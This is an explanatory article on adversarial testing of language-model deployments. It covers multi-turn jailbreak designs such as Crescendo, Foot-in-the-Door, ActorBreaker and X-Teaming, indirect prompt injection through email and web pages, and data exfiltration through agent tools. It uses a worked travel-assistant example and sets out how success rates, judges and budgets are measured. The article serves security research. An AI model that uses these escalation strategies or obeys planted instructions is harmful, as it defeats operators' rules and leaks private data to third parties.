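# Multi-turn attacks, context manipulation and data exfiltration tests on language-model deployments

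## The deployments under attack and the terms of a test

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the attacks mostly consist of ordinary text. Testers use three kinds of attack. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads a request over several messages, each of which may look innocent. In context manipulation, the attacker plants text in the material the model reads. In data exfiltration tests, testers try to extract information from the model's training data or from the text it is currently processing.

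People usually use a language model as part of a deployment, which consists of a developer's model and the instructions, tools, data sources and filters that an operator (a business or a person) has added to it. A weakness can lie in the model or in something the operator added, so testing one does not show whether the other is secure.

### What the model reads

A deployment is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers (the weights) fixed by training. The model takes in text and computes a continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The weights normally stay the same while people use the model, so any information specific to a conversation has to be in the text the model receives. This text is called the context, and the operator's software reassembles it for each reply.

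The context usually opens with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The conversation history comes next, with each earlier turn consisting of a message to the model and its reply. Many deployments add documents the software has looked up for the current question, and some add notes from earlier conversations, called memory. Tool results also go into the context. For example, if the model writes a request to open a web page, the software opens the page and adds it to the context before the model continues. A model that works through tools over several steps is an agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, list what an agent's run leaves behind: instructions, search queries, documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, messages between agents and the final response.

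Filters are separate programs, often language models themselves, that check the user's message or the model's reply and can end the exchange. The US standards agency NIST (2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers can get past filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

In *AgentSecBench*, a benchmark for agent security, Alpay and Alpay (2026) distinguish the system policy, the user's instruction, retrieved content and tool output, but note that the model receives them joined into a single sequence. A conventional program would keep commands and data separate. NIST traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of this separation and compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs outside text as a command.

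Developers try to restore the boundary with tags that mark who wrote each part, and they also rank the writers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. Each instruction's authority level determines which one the model should follow.

Models do not track the tags reliably. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded a piece of text. The training texts were identical under every tag, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags themselves. The researchers then wrapped a short conversation about gardening entirely in the tag for user text. The classifiers still gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average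 probability of 85% of being reasoning and 2% of being user text. This result comes from gpt-oss-20b, though measurements on other models pointed the same way.

So a tag or a warning in the system prompt influences the model but doesn't guarantee compliance. Alpay and Alpay contrast such annotations with measures that act before the model reads anything. If the software removes a record from the context, the model cannot copy it, and could reproduce it only by generating the same string independently or getting it from another source.

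### A travel agency's assistant

Suppose a travel agency has an assistant on its website that reads the agency's email, searches company documents and opens web pages. Its system prompt forbids it to recommend competing agencies and contains a fake booking number, LK-20417. A tester put the number there as a canary, a false secret that anyone can recognise if it appears where it should not.

Suppose a customer asks whether a hotel has confirmed a late arrival. The context holds the system prompt with its rule and its number, the earlier turns, the new question, an email from the hotel, and a page of the company handbook on late arrivals. The agency wrote some of this text, the customer wrote some, and a stranger wrote the email.

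A multi-turn attack enters through the conversation history. A customer who asks outright for the name of a rival agency will probably get a refusal, so they might first ask how agencies differ, then what a specialist in rail holidays does well, and only later ask for an example. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such attacks, defines the reply at turn t as r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}), where M is the model, q_t the new message and H_{t−1} everything said before. The attacker controls q_t directly and, through it, shapes the history for the next turn, including the model's own words.

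Context manipulation can work through the hotel's email, which might contain a line telling the assistant to send customers to another agency. A customer could also manipulate the context by pasting in an invented transcript in which the assistant has already recommended rivals. A data exfiltration test checks whether an attacker can obtain the booking number by any of these routes.

### The attacker who is the user and the attacker who is not

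The customer who coaxes a competitor's name out of the assistant performs a jailbreak, in which the user gets the model to produce what its rules forbid. The writer of the hotel's email, who may never see the assistant, performs an indirect prompt injection by hiding instructions in content that the model reads while it works for someone else.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*, when people assumed that attackers typed their own messages. They asked, "What if it is not the user prompting?" An attacker can leave text on a web page for a search to retrieve, send it by email, or trick a user into copying and pasting it. Their demonstrations, against Microsoft's Bing Chat among others, are now dated, but attackers can still use these routes wherever a model reads web pages, mail or other people's files.

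NIST distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect prompt injections by what the attacker can do. A jailbreaker needs query access, the ability to send the model messages. An attacker who plants instructions needs control over a resource that the model will read. In an indirect injection, the user is often the victim rather than the attacker, so banning abusive accounts does not stop the attack.

Writers use the term "prompt injection" differently. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, treats jailbreaking as a separate issue. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as a problem of embarrassing output. NIST, however, classes some attacks by the user as "direct prompt injection". An attack's name in a study is therefore a poor guide to its design, and it is safer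 to check who wrote the hostile text and who was using the model at the time.

### Data in the context and data in the weights

The agency put the booking number in the context and can remove it, after which the assistant can no longer leak it. Suppose the developer's training data also included an old agency brochure with a manager's private telephone number. If the model has memorized that passage, the number is in the weights, where the agency cannot delete it, and it could appear in another business's deployment. NIST divides the methods for removing such data into exact methods, which retrain the model from scratch or from a saved checkpoint, and approximate methods, which require less computation but offer weaker privacy.

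A tester can check for leaks of data in the context by planting a canary and searching for it. To check for leaks of data in the weights, the tester has to know what the training set contained or find some way to infer it. Deciding whether a given text was in the training data is a separate problem, called membership inference.

In either place, a canary such as LK-20417 proves a leak if it appears in a reply to a stranger. Alpay and Alpay note that its absence doesn't rule out a leak, because the secret may have escaped in a paraphrase that an exact search misses. For example, an assistant that spells the digits out as words would pass the test.

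### Willison's three conditions for data theft

An outsider who wants the booking number needs more than a well-placed email. Willison sets out three conditions which together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- it has some way to send data out.

The travel assistant meets all of them. It holds the booking number and can read other customers' mail. Anyone can write to its inbox or publish a web page. It has no tool for sending email, but it can open pages, and the address of a requested page can carry information to whoever runs the site. Willison adds images that load from an outside server and links that the user clicks, and an operator who checks only for a "send" button will miss all these channels.

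The conditions concern theft by a third party. An attacker who is the customer needs no other channel to get data out, because they can read it in the reply on their screen. Other harm is also possible when the conditions are absent. For example, a planted line of text could make the assistant recommend a rival without touching any private data.

The three conditions also show that an attack is possible, but not how often one would succeed. Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker could "easily trick" an agent with all three. His collected notes, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, report a July 2026 evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against the company's coding agent in automatic mode. He asked for more independent confirmation and still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. On that view, the operator should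 remove one of the conditions entirely. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which appeared in ChatGPT in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests for this purpose. It leaves planted instructions in the context, where they can still distort an answer.

### The parts of a test

To learn how often an attack works, a tester has to fix who is attacking what, with which means, and what counts as success. Two tests of the travel assistant might look like this:

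| Part | A customer seeks a competitor's name | A stranger seeks the booking number |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A reply that recommends a rival agency | The number in a web request to the stranger's site |
| Access | Types messages and reads replies | Sends email to the inbox and sees requests to the site |
| Query budget | Three conversations of up to ten turns | One email, with no second try |
| Target | The assistant with its system prompt, tools and filters | The same assistant, while a customer asks a harmless question |
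| Judge | A person who reads the conversation | A program that searches the log of web requests |
| Success rate | Share of test cases with at least one success | Share of test cases in which the number gets out |

Access covers both what the attacker can see and what the attacker can do. Zhang and colleagues use a strict black-box setting, in which the attacker can only send and read text and cannot see the weights, the system prompt, the safety filters or the probabilities behind each word. An attacker who has the weights can choose from many more methods. A test also needs to specify the target precisely, including its system prompt and the settings that govern randomness, because a result for the bare model may not carry over to the agency's assistant.

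The query budget is the number of turns, retries and restarts the attacker may use. The judge decides whether an attempt has reached the goal, and is always a stand-in for the success criterion the tester has in mind. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between criterion and judge in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. For the travel assistant, the criterion is "recommends a competitor". A program that searches replies for the names of rival firms would count as a success a reply that names a rival but declines to recommend it, and would miss a recommendation of "the agency across the square".

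With agents, the judge also has to check the tool calls, because, as Wang and colleagues argue, a correct final answer does not show whether the calls behind it were justified. An agent may give the customer an accurate, polite reply about the late arrival while sending the booking number out in a web request.

The attack success rate then sums up the outcomes, and its denominator needs stating. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common form:

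ASR = (1/n) × the number of goals i for which J(q_i, y_it) = 1 on at least one attempt t ≤ K

Here n is the number of goals, q_i a goal, y_it the model's response on attempt t, J the judge and K the largest number of attempts allowed. The formula gives a share of goals. Suppose a tester runs 20 test cases with five attempts each, and eight attempts succeed, spread over six cases. The success rate is 30% of test cases and 8% of attempts. Both figures are correct, so a reader needs the denominator to know which one is being reported.

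Allowing more attempts raises the share of goals achieved, even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt therefore grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. The formula is only an illustration, because real attackers learn from their failures and some goals are harder than others. The choice of judge, which decides whether an attempt succeeded, matters as much. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack scored 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another.

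Some outcomes would have occurred without any attack. For example, the assistant might occasionally name a rival when answering a harmless question. Alpay and Alpay therefore pair each hostile input with a harmless one and subtract the outcome's rate on the harmless inputs from its rate on the hostile ones.

Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give a medical parallel: nobody would compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Comparing a success rate that allows ten tries with one that allows a single try is the same mistake, and a larger sample does not fix it.

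### Kinds of evidence

In a laboratory, researchers can change one part of a test while holding the rest fixed, which lets them find out what makes an attack succeed. The setting is usually artificial, however, with simulated inboxes and requests from a standard list. Research on memorized text depends on whether anyone outside the developer knows what is in the training set. If they do, researchers can check a suspicious passage against the original, but with most commercial models they have to rely on indirect evidence.

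Competitions and expert red teams use human attackers, which shows what skill and persistence can find, but human effort is harder to standardise than a program's. Case reports describe attacks on products in use, including some that leaked real data, but rarely record how many attempts failed. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a single successful example demonstrates a vulnerability but does not establish how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes. Developers can test complete deployments, including defences that outsiders cannot inspect, and they decide which results to publish.

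A low success rate from any of these sources depends on who attacked and when. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck could find.

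## Automated attackers in conversation

A customer who wants the travel assistant to name a competitor can keep rephrasing the request whenever the assistant declines. Testing this way by hand is slow, so researchers often have a second language model play the customer. This attacker model writes the messages, the target answers them, and a program repeats the exchange for every goal on a list. Success rates differ widely, even for the same attack on the same model. Much of the difference comes from how long the attacker may search and who judges the replies.

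### The attack loop

MT-JailBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, treats a multi-turn attack as a loop with four steps at each turn t:

- q_t ~ G(π, x, H_{t−1}, e_{<t}; γ). A generator G writes the next message q_t from a strategy π, the goal x, the conversation so far H_{t−1} and the earlier scores e_{<t}. The setting γ records whether the attacker plans all its messages in advance (offline) or writes each one after reading the last reply (online).
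- r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}). The target M replies.
- e_t = E(r_t, x). A judge E scores the reply against the goal.
- a_t = C(H_t, e_t). A control rule C picks the next action, which may be to go on, retry the turn, return to an earlier turn or the start, or stop.

When C calls for a retry, a fifth part, U, rewrites the failed message: q_t ← U(q_t, e_t).

For the travel assistant, x is a reply that recommends a rival agency, and π might be a customer's gradual move from asking about agencies in general to asking about one in particular. Suppose the judge scores replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a clear recommendation). The answer about how agencies differ gets a 2 because it recommends no agency, and C continues the attack. The answer about rail specialists gets a 3. G then generates a request for an example, the assistant declines, and the score drops to 1. C triggers a retry. The program deletes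 the request and the refusal from the conversation, and U substitutes a milder question about what to look for in a rail specialist. The next question is which agency fits that description. The assistant names one, the reply scores 5, and the attack ends.

The finished transcript has four turns, but the attacker needed five exchanges with the assistant to produce it. Zhang and colleagues call each exchange an interaction. They cap turns and interactions separately because an attack limited to five turns can still take dozens of interactions when the attacker retries or restarts.

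The deletion helps the attacker too, because the assistant receives the milder question with no refusal in its context, while the attacker keeps a record of what failed. A program using the model's API, the interface for software, can resend any version of the conversation, but a customer on the agency's website may have no way to delete a sent message.

### Five designs

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe Crescendo, an attack that begins with a general question and then refers back to the target's own replies. This lets the attacker avoid stating the goal. For example, a customer could ask about "the second kind you mentioned" without typing anything forbidden. The researchers first ran the attack by hand. When a question failed, they rewrote it if the chat service allowed editing, and otherwise opened a new session.

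In the automated version, GPT-4 acts as the attacker. It receives examples of successful attacks, the target's latest reply, a summary of the target's earlier replies and the judge's scores. After a refusal, the program removes the question from the target's history and tries another, up to ten times. GPT-4 is also the judge, and another call to GPT-4 reviews the judge's reasoning. The researchers added this review because the judge sometimes found that a reply fulfilled the task but did not mark it as a success because it broke safety rules.

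*Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) has a model draft a chain of messages in advance, then compares each reply with the goal by semantic similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Let S(t) be the similarity for the reply at turn t, and S′(t) the similarity for the reply to the same message sent without any history. The attack continues if S(t) exceeds both S(t−1) and S′(t), which means the conversation is getting closer to the goal and the earlier turns are helping. It goes back a turn if S(t) < S(t−1) < S′(t), when the message would do better without the history. Otherwise it rewrites the message. Because similarity measures subject matter rather than compliance, a separate judge model decides whether the attack has succeeded.

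The Foot-in-the-Door attack is named after a finding in psychology that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In *Foot-In-The-Door*, Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a helper model to write twelve messages that escalate from harmless to fully explicit, which their program sends to the target in order. If the target refuses a message, the program drops it and checks the target's last reply that wasn't a refusal. If that reply was milder than the question called for, the program asks the target to revise it to match. If the reply already matched the question, the program inserts an intermediate message to make the next step smaller. The attack took an average of 16 queries per goal.

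ActorBreaker, which some studies call ActorAttack, approaches the goal through people and things connected with it, called actors. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, borrowed the idea from Bruno Latour's actor-network theory and sorted the actors into six kinds, including those who create, distribute or regulate the thing in question. For the travel assistant, the actors might include a guidebook author and a trade association, each offering a separate path to a rival's name. The attacker model first writes the whole conversation, inventing the target's replies, and can then use the same messages on several targets. An optional step adapts the messages to the real replies.

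*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2025) splits the attacker's work among a planner, a writer, a scorer and an optimiser. The planner can draft 50 plans for a goal, each with a persona, a setting and a route from neutral talk to the goal. The scorer rates every reply from 1 to 5. If the score drops, the optimiser writes a critique of the message and revises it accordingly, up to four times in the standard configuration. If a plan fails, the attacker tries the next one.

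### Conflicting success rates

Each team reported high success rates for its own design and lower ones for its rivals. Chain of Attack scored especially low in other teams' tests. Against GPT-4o, on goals from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, it succeeded on 1% of goals in tests by Weng and colleagues, 17.5% in tests by Rahman and colleagues and 18.8% in tests by Ren and colleagues. It reached 92.5% when Zhang and colleagues gave it a large budget and used its own judge. The attacker model, budget and judge varied across the published comparisons, and any of these could account for much of the gap.

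The counting method can also change the size of one attack's lead over another. In the 2024 Crescendo study, Russinovich and colleagues tested each attack on GPT-4 with 50 tasks and ran most attacks ten times per task. Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs, and at least once on 98% of tasks. The attack with the second-highest per-task rate succeeded in 37.0% of runs, and at least once on 86.0% of tasks, so Crescendo led it by 19 points per run but 12 per task. They ran Chain of Attack in its default configuration instead of ten separate times, and it scored 22% on both measures.

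A wider search can make a moderately successful attack succeed almost every time. On a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training, Rahman and colleagues raised X-Teaming's success from 70.7% to 97.6% of goals by increasing the number of plans from 10 to 40. Using 50 plans brought no further gain. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each request without changing its wording. Keyword matching counted every goal as a success, while a judge model counted half. The same researchers also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

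### A comparison under equal conditions

Zhang and colleagues ran all five attacks on the same 159 HarmBench behaviours, with Qwen2.5-32B as the attacker model, to separate the effects of the attacks from those of the test conditions. They report success rates as shares of behaviours. Every conversation had at most five turns. Under the larger budget, each attack had up to 50 interactions and settings based on its original paper, including ten plans for X-Teaming and five actors for ActorBreaker. Under the smaller budget, each attack had ten interactions, at most three retries per turn, a single plan or actor, and no restarts.

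The attacks also used different judges. Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming shared one that scored on a five-point scale, while Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door each had its own yes-or-no judge. For a stricter count, Zhang and colleagues required all three judges to agree. The table gives success rates in per cent, with GPT-4o before the slash and GPT-5 after it.

| Attack | Own judge, 50 interactions | Own judge, 10 interactions | All three judges, 50 interactions | All three judges, 10 interactions |
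|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 / 24.1 | 79.3 / 24.8 | 64.8 / 19.0 | 67.3 / 18.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 / 81.1 | 80.5 / 45.9 | 49.1 / 20.8 | 44.7 / 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 / 35.2 | 30.8 / 15.1 | 43.4 / 25.8 | 19.5 / 10.7 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 / 71.1 | 79.3 / 65.4 | 17.6 / 12.0 | 17.6 / 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 / 56.6 | 71.7 / 31.8 | 72.6 / 37.7 | 59.8 / 25.2 |

With the larger budget and each attack's own judge, Chain of Attack leads on both models, and Crescendo comes fourth on GPT-4o and last on GPT-5. With the smaller budget and all three judges, Crescendo leads on GPT-4o and comes second to X-Teaming on GPT-5.

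The attacks' success rates fall for different reasons. Foot-in-the-Door's rate on GPT-4o falls from 86.8% to 17.6% when all judges must agree, and the smaller budget does not lower it further. ActorBreaker depends more on the budget, because it makes progress by switching to a new actor when one fails. Chain of Attack on GPT-5 is affected by both. Its rate falls from 81.1% to 45.9% under the smaller budget and to 20.8% when all judges must agree. Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o rises by five points with fewer interactions. The smaller budget can hardly have caused that increase, so differences of this size in the table may be due to chance.

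Many disagreements between judges concern partial successes. For example, the travel assistant might say that it cannot recommend competitors but add that the firm across the square is good for rail holidays. The judge from Foot-in-the-Door counts a reply as a success, despite any disclaimer, if it contains the forbidden content in enough detail. The five-point scale reserves its top score for a reply that fulfils the request without any deviation. Even the two yes-or-no judges disagreed on Foot-in-the-Door's output, where the judge from Chain of Attack gave less than half the success rate that Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges built for one attack may overfit to it.

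The stricter count has weaknesses too. All three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes. An attack also stops once its own judge marks it a success, so Foot-in-the-Door may have stopped at partial successes that it could have improved under a stricter judge. The 17.6% figure may therefore understate what the method can do.

The more interactions an attacker is allowed, the more a lenient judge inflates the measured success rate. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed replies, its errors are independent, and the attacker stops at the first acceptance. Even if no reply ever met the goal, the attacker would record a false success for about 18% of goals within ten interactions and about 64% within 50.

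### Which parts of an attack matter

Because the five attacks ran in one loop, Zhang and colleagues could swap parts between them. They started from Crescendo, with GPT-4o as the target and 20 interactions per goal. Replacing Crescendo's generator with one from any of the other four attacks lowered the success rate substantially, while changing the refinement or the control rule had less effect. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under equal conditions, both write each message after reading the target's last reply, which may explain their advantage. To make the parts interchangeable, Zhang and colleagues removed Chain of Attack's ability to go back a turn and the step in which Foot-in-the-Door asks the target to revise a mild reply, so the results are weaker evidence about the original versions.

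Rahman and colleagues argued that an attacker needs varied plans, and measured much greater variety in X-Teaming's plans than in ActorBreaker's. Zhang and colleagues tested whether planned variety was necessary. They reran Crescendo's generator up to 15 times with one fixed strategy and a high randomness setting, and compared it with X-Teaming's generator, which had a new plan for each run. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming's eventually caught up. X-Teaming's plans produced more varied opening messages, but averaged over all turns against Llama 3 70B, its conversations were about as similar to one another as Crescendo's were.

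### Fixed scripts

An adaptive attacker produces a different conversation for every target. If a travel agency updates its assistant and the success rate changes, the cause may be the update or chance variation in the attacker's messages. A fixed dataset removes this uncertainty because every test uses the same stored messages.

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,053 dialogues in Chinese and English, each three to ten turns long. Annotators played the user in conversations with GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM, using one of seven types of attack, such as role play, false arguments or a gradual change of topic. To test another model, Cao and colleagues have it answer each user turn with the preceding recorded dialogue as its history. Judge models score each reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest score becomes the score for the dialogue, since one unsafe reply can make a whole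 conversation unsafe.

Every target therefore faces the same conditions, but in a conversation that it might never have had. A travel assistant that would have declined at the second turn may be given a context that already contains a friendly discussion of rival agencies, and the test measures only how it continues. The models also scored similarly on some measures, with all those listed averaging between 6.64 and 6.96 out of ten for recognising risks in aggressive dialogues.

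The larger *MultiBreak* contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful intents. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write the attacks and tested the attacks on several target models. They kept the conversations that worked, rewrote promising but inconsistent ones and discarded the rest, so the selection favours high success rates. On GPT-4.1-mini, 74.8% of the conversations succeeded on the first try according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and 80.4% according to a GPT-based judge. Within ten tries the rates rose to 88.4% and 93.2%. These are shares of conversations, several of which may pursue the same intent, so they are not directly comparable with the shares of behaviours in MT-JailBench.

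Even with a fixed attack script, the measured success rate depends on the judge. On a small DeepSeek model, MultiBreak's first-try success rate was 83.3% under Llama Guard and 26.6% under the GPT-based judge. Human reviewers agreed with the GPT-based judge on 13.4% of sampled conversations with the DeepSeek model and 91.3% of those with GPT-4.1-mini. They agreed with Llama Guard on 77.2% of the DeepSeek sample, but it flagged 60% of the cases they considered harmless.

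Russinovich and colleagues explained in 2024 that realistic multi-turn datasets are hard to build because each message depends on what the particular target has just said. If a scripted customer asks "which of those two is better for trains?", the question makes no sense unless the assistant has named two people. Song and colleagues checked that their scripts stay coherent from turn to turn, but a script still can't be adapted after a refusal or an unexpected opening. Experiments by Yang and colleagues in 2024 give some idea of how much this lowers the success rate. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chain of Attack succeeded for 28% of 50 goals in its basic version and for 68% with feedback from the target, although acting on feedback also takes more queries.

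A deployment that resists one collection of attacks may not resist a different attacker. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model on safety data that Ren and colleagues had made with ActorBreaker, then tested it. ActorBreaker succeeded on 21.4% of goals, while X-Teaming, which also searched more widely, succeeded on 91.8%. A fixed dataset is therefore better for comparing versions of a deployment than for estimating its resistance to an attacker who adapts.

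### Success rates on newer models

Zhang and colleagues also combined Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and control rule to make CrescendoX. They tested it on 21 models with up to 20 interactions, no restarts and only the five-point judge. It outperformed both source attacks on 19 of the models. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where Crescendo did better, with success rates of 30.8% and 21.4%. CrescendoX succeeded 99.4% of the time on the small open model Ministral 3 8B, 63.5% on Gemini 3 Pro and 38.7% on GPT-5. Results for commercial models may reflect filters around the model as well as the model itself.

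X-Teaming alone succeeded on 3.1% of goals against Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas Rahman and colleagues reported 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. They allowed up to 50 plans of ten turns each, while this test allowed one plan. Because both the model and the number of plans differ, we can't tell from the two figures how much safer the later model is.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) report more recent rates in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They tested 159 HarmBench behaviours over five turns, with GPT-4o scoring the responses on a five-point scale. X-Teaming succeeded for 13.8% of behaviours on GPT-5.6 Luna and 46.5% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. ActorBreaker succeeded for 8.2% and 26.4%, respectively. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used Qwen2.5-32B, from a 2024 model family, as the attacker. A newer attacker might do better against the same targets, since the strength of an automated attack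 depends partly on the model that writes it.

Repeated tries raise attack success rates considerably. *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes an attacker trained only by attacking Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers replayed its messages unchanged on newer models. On Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker succeeded for 13.2% of HarmBench goals with one try and 52.8% with ten, compared with 10.7% and 40.9% for Crescendo. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker's rates were 45.3% and 89.9%. If Crescendo's ten tries on Opus had been independent, each with a 10.7% chance of success, it would have reached about 68% rather than 40.9%, so some goals are probably much harder than others.

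*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts universal jailbreaks, which are single-turn or multi-turn techniques that succeed in more than 75% of cases in at least one domain of misuse. In tests published in August 2026, the testers found numerous universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A conversation tailored to a single goal may still succeed against a model without a universal jailbreak. For models on which the search failed, the leaderboard gives the minimum amount that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend to find a reliable technique.

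## Controlled experiments on why several turns succeed where one fails

Attackers who spread a request over several turns often succeed where a single message fails. In *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one message and 86% of the time with five turns. Three competing explanations could explain such gaps. First, a customer with five turns has five chances to get a rival agency's name out of the travel assistant. Second, the conversation adds text to the context, which may weaken the system prompt's influence. Third, the order of the questions may matter, because each one is only a small step from the answer before it.

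A simple comparison can't separate these explanations, because attempts and text both increase with the number of turns. Song and colleagues compared single prompts with scripted conversations for the same harmful intents. In the categories where single prompts did worst, six turns raised first-try success by up to 44.8%. But a different program wrote the single prompts, and the researchers had selected the conversations partly because they worked. A fairer test gives the single-message attacker about as many calls to the target as the multi-turn attacker gets. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) does this for its baselines.

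### Repeating a request and escalating it

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 multi-turn attacks and ran experiments to separate the explanations. The experiments tried 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard list, in three ways. The direct attack made each request once. The repeated attack made it up to ten times, with slight rewording after each refusal. The gradual escalation attack used Foot-in-the-Door with up to ten turns. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

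| Attack | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34 | 43 | 12 | 5 |
| Repeated request | 37 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| Gradual escalation | 96 | 82 | 71 | 44 |

Repetition added between two and six percentage points, and escalation added at least 35 more, so extra attempts seem to explain little of the gap. But the attacker repeated the requests within one conversation, where each new attempt followed earlier refusals. Someone who opens a new chat for each attempt might do better. The two kinds of conversation also had similar numbers of turns but may have differed in word count, since a refusal is usually shorter than an answer.

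The choice of judge is a bigger concern. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o with JailbreakBench's instructions to score replies from 1 to 5, and counted a request as successful if any reply scored 4 or more. In the MT-JailBench comparison, most of Foot-in-the-Door's successes on GPT-4o disappeared when three judges had to agree. The 71% in the table may likewise include many partial answers. Using the same judge for all three attacks doesn't remove the problem, because a lenient judge can overrate the many borderline replies that escalation produces but has no room to overrate flat refusals. Some of the gap between repetition and escalation could therefore come from the judge, and measuring how much would require rescoring the replies.

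Another of their experiments used ActorAttack, also known as ActorBreaker. This attack approaches its goal through related people and things, called actors, so more actors give the attacker more routes to try. As the number of actors rose from one to five, success increased on all three target models and then levelled off. Removing the step where the attacker drafts the whole conversation in advance lowered success substantially. This also suggests that a planned path helps in a way that extra attempts do not, although the same judge scored these replies.

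### Rising, flat and shuffled questions

To test the effect of order more directly, Li and colleagues used an attack that asks a series of preparatory questions, each labelled by how harmful it is, before the final harmful one. The preparatory questions go from mild to severe in the rising sequence, stay mild in the flat sequence, and mix the levels in the shuffled sequence. All three sequences have the same number of turns. The table gives the percentage of 50 harmful final questions that succeeded.

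| Model | Rising | Flat | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| Vicuna 13B | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Mistral | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| ChatGLM | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama 3 | 82 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72 | 48 | 66 |

The rising sequence did best or tied for best on every model, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that order matters, but it beat both alternatives by a wide margin only on Llama 3. The flat sequence did exactly as well as the rising one on both Vicuna models. The shuffled sequence equalled the rising one on Mistral and fell short by only three questions out of 50 on Qwen2. Several of the other gaps are also small. The rising sequence led the flat one by eight points on ChatGLM, which could easily be chance, since a success rate of about 70% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

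A finding in *TROJail* (2025), which describes a method for training multi-turn attackers, may explain why shuffled questions did poorly on the Vicuna models. Inserting overly harmful messages at the start or in the middle of a conversation lowered the attack's success, apparently because they triggered refusals. A shuffled sequence can open with a severe question, while the rising and flat sequences both begin mildly. On the Vicuna models, the order of the questions may therefore help only by avoiding an early refusal. Avoiding an early refusal can't fully explain the results on Llama 3, where a sequence that stayed mild did much worse than one that escalated.

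How a sequence escalates can matter as much as whether it escalates. Li and colleagues compared seven schedules that never became milder and ended at the same level after four steps. Final success on Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 96%, and the schedules at the two extremes differed only in which of the last two steps was larger. It is therefore risky to draw a general rule about escalation from one schedule. The order experiment also used only small open models from 2024 or earlier.

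### How much of a conversation a replay needs

Once an attacker has found a conversation that works, the early turns may no longer be necessary. Wei and colleagues tested this by removing messages from the beginning and sending the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation. The target wrote new replies. They define the effective horizon at turn j as

H = the smallest k for which v′_k ≥ v_j − ε

Here v_j is the judge's score at turn j in the original conversation, v′_k is the score after replaying only the last k messages, and ε is the largest drop in score that still counts as recovery. H/j is the share of the attacker's messages needed to recover the score. If no replay recovers the score, the horizon is undefined.

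In the conversation where the travel assistant named a competitor, the customer asked how agencies differ, what rail specialists do well, what to look for in one, and which agency fits that description. The last reply scored 5. When a tester sends only the last question, the assistant has not given any description, so it asks what the customer means and scores 1. When the tester starts a new conversation with the last two questions, the assistant describes a good rail specialist, names a competitor and scores 5. The effective horizon is two, and the share is 2/4, or 0.5.

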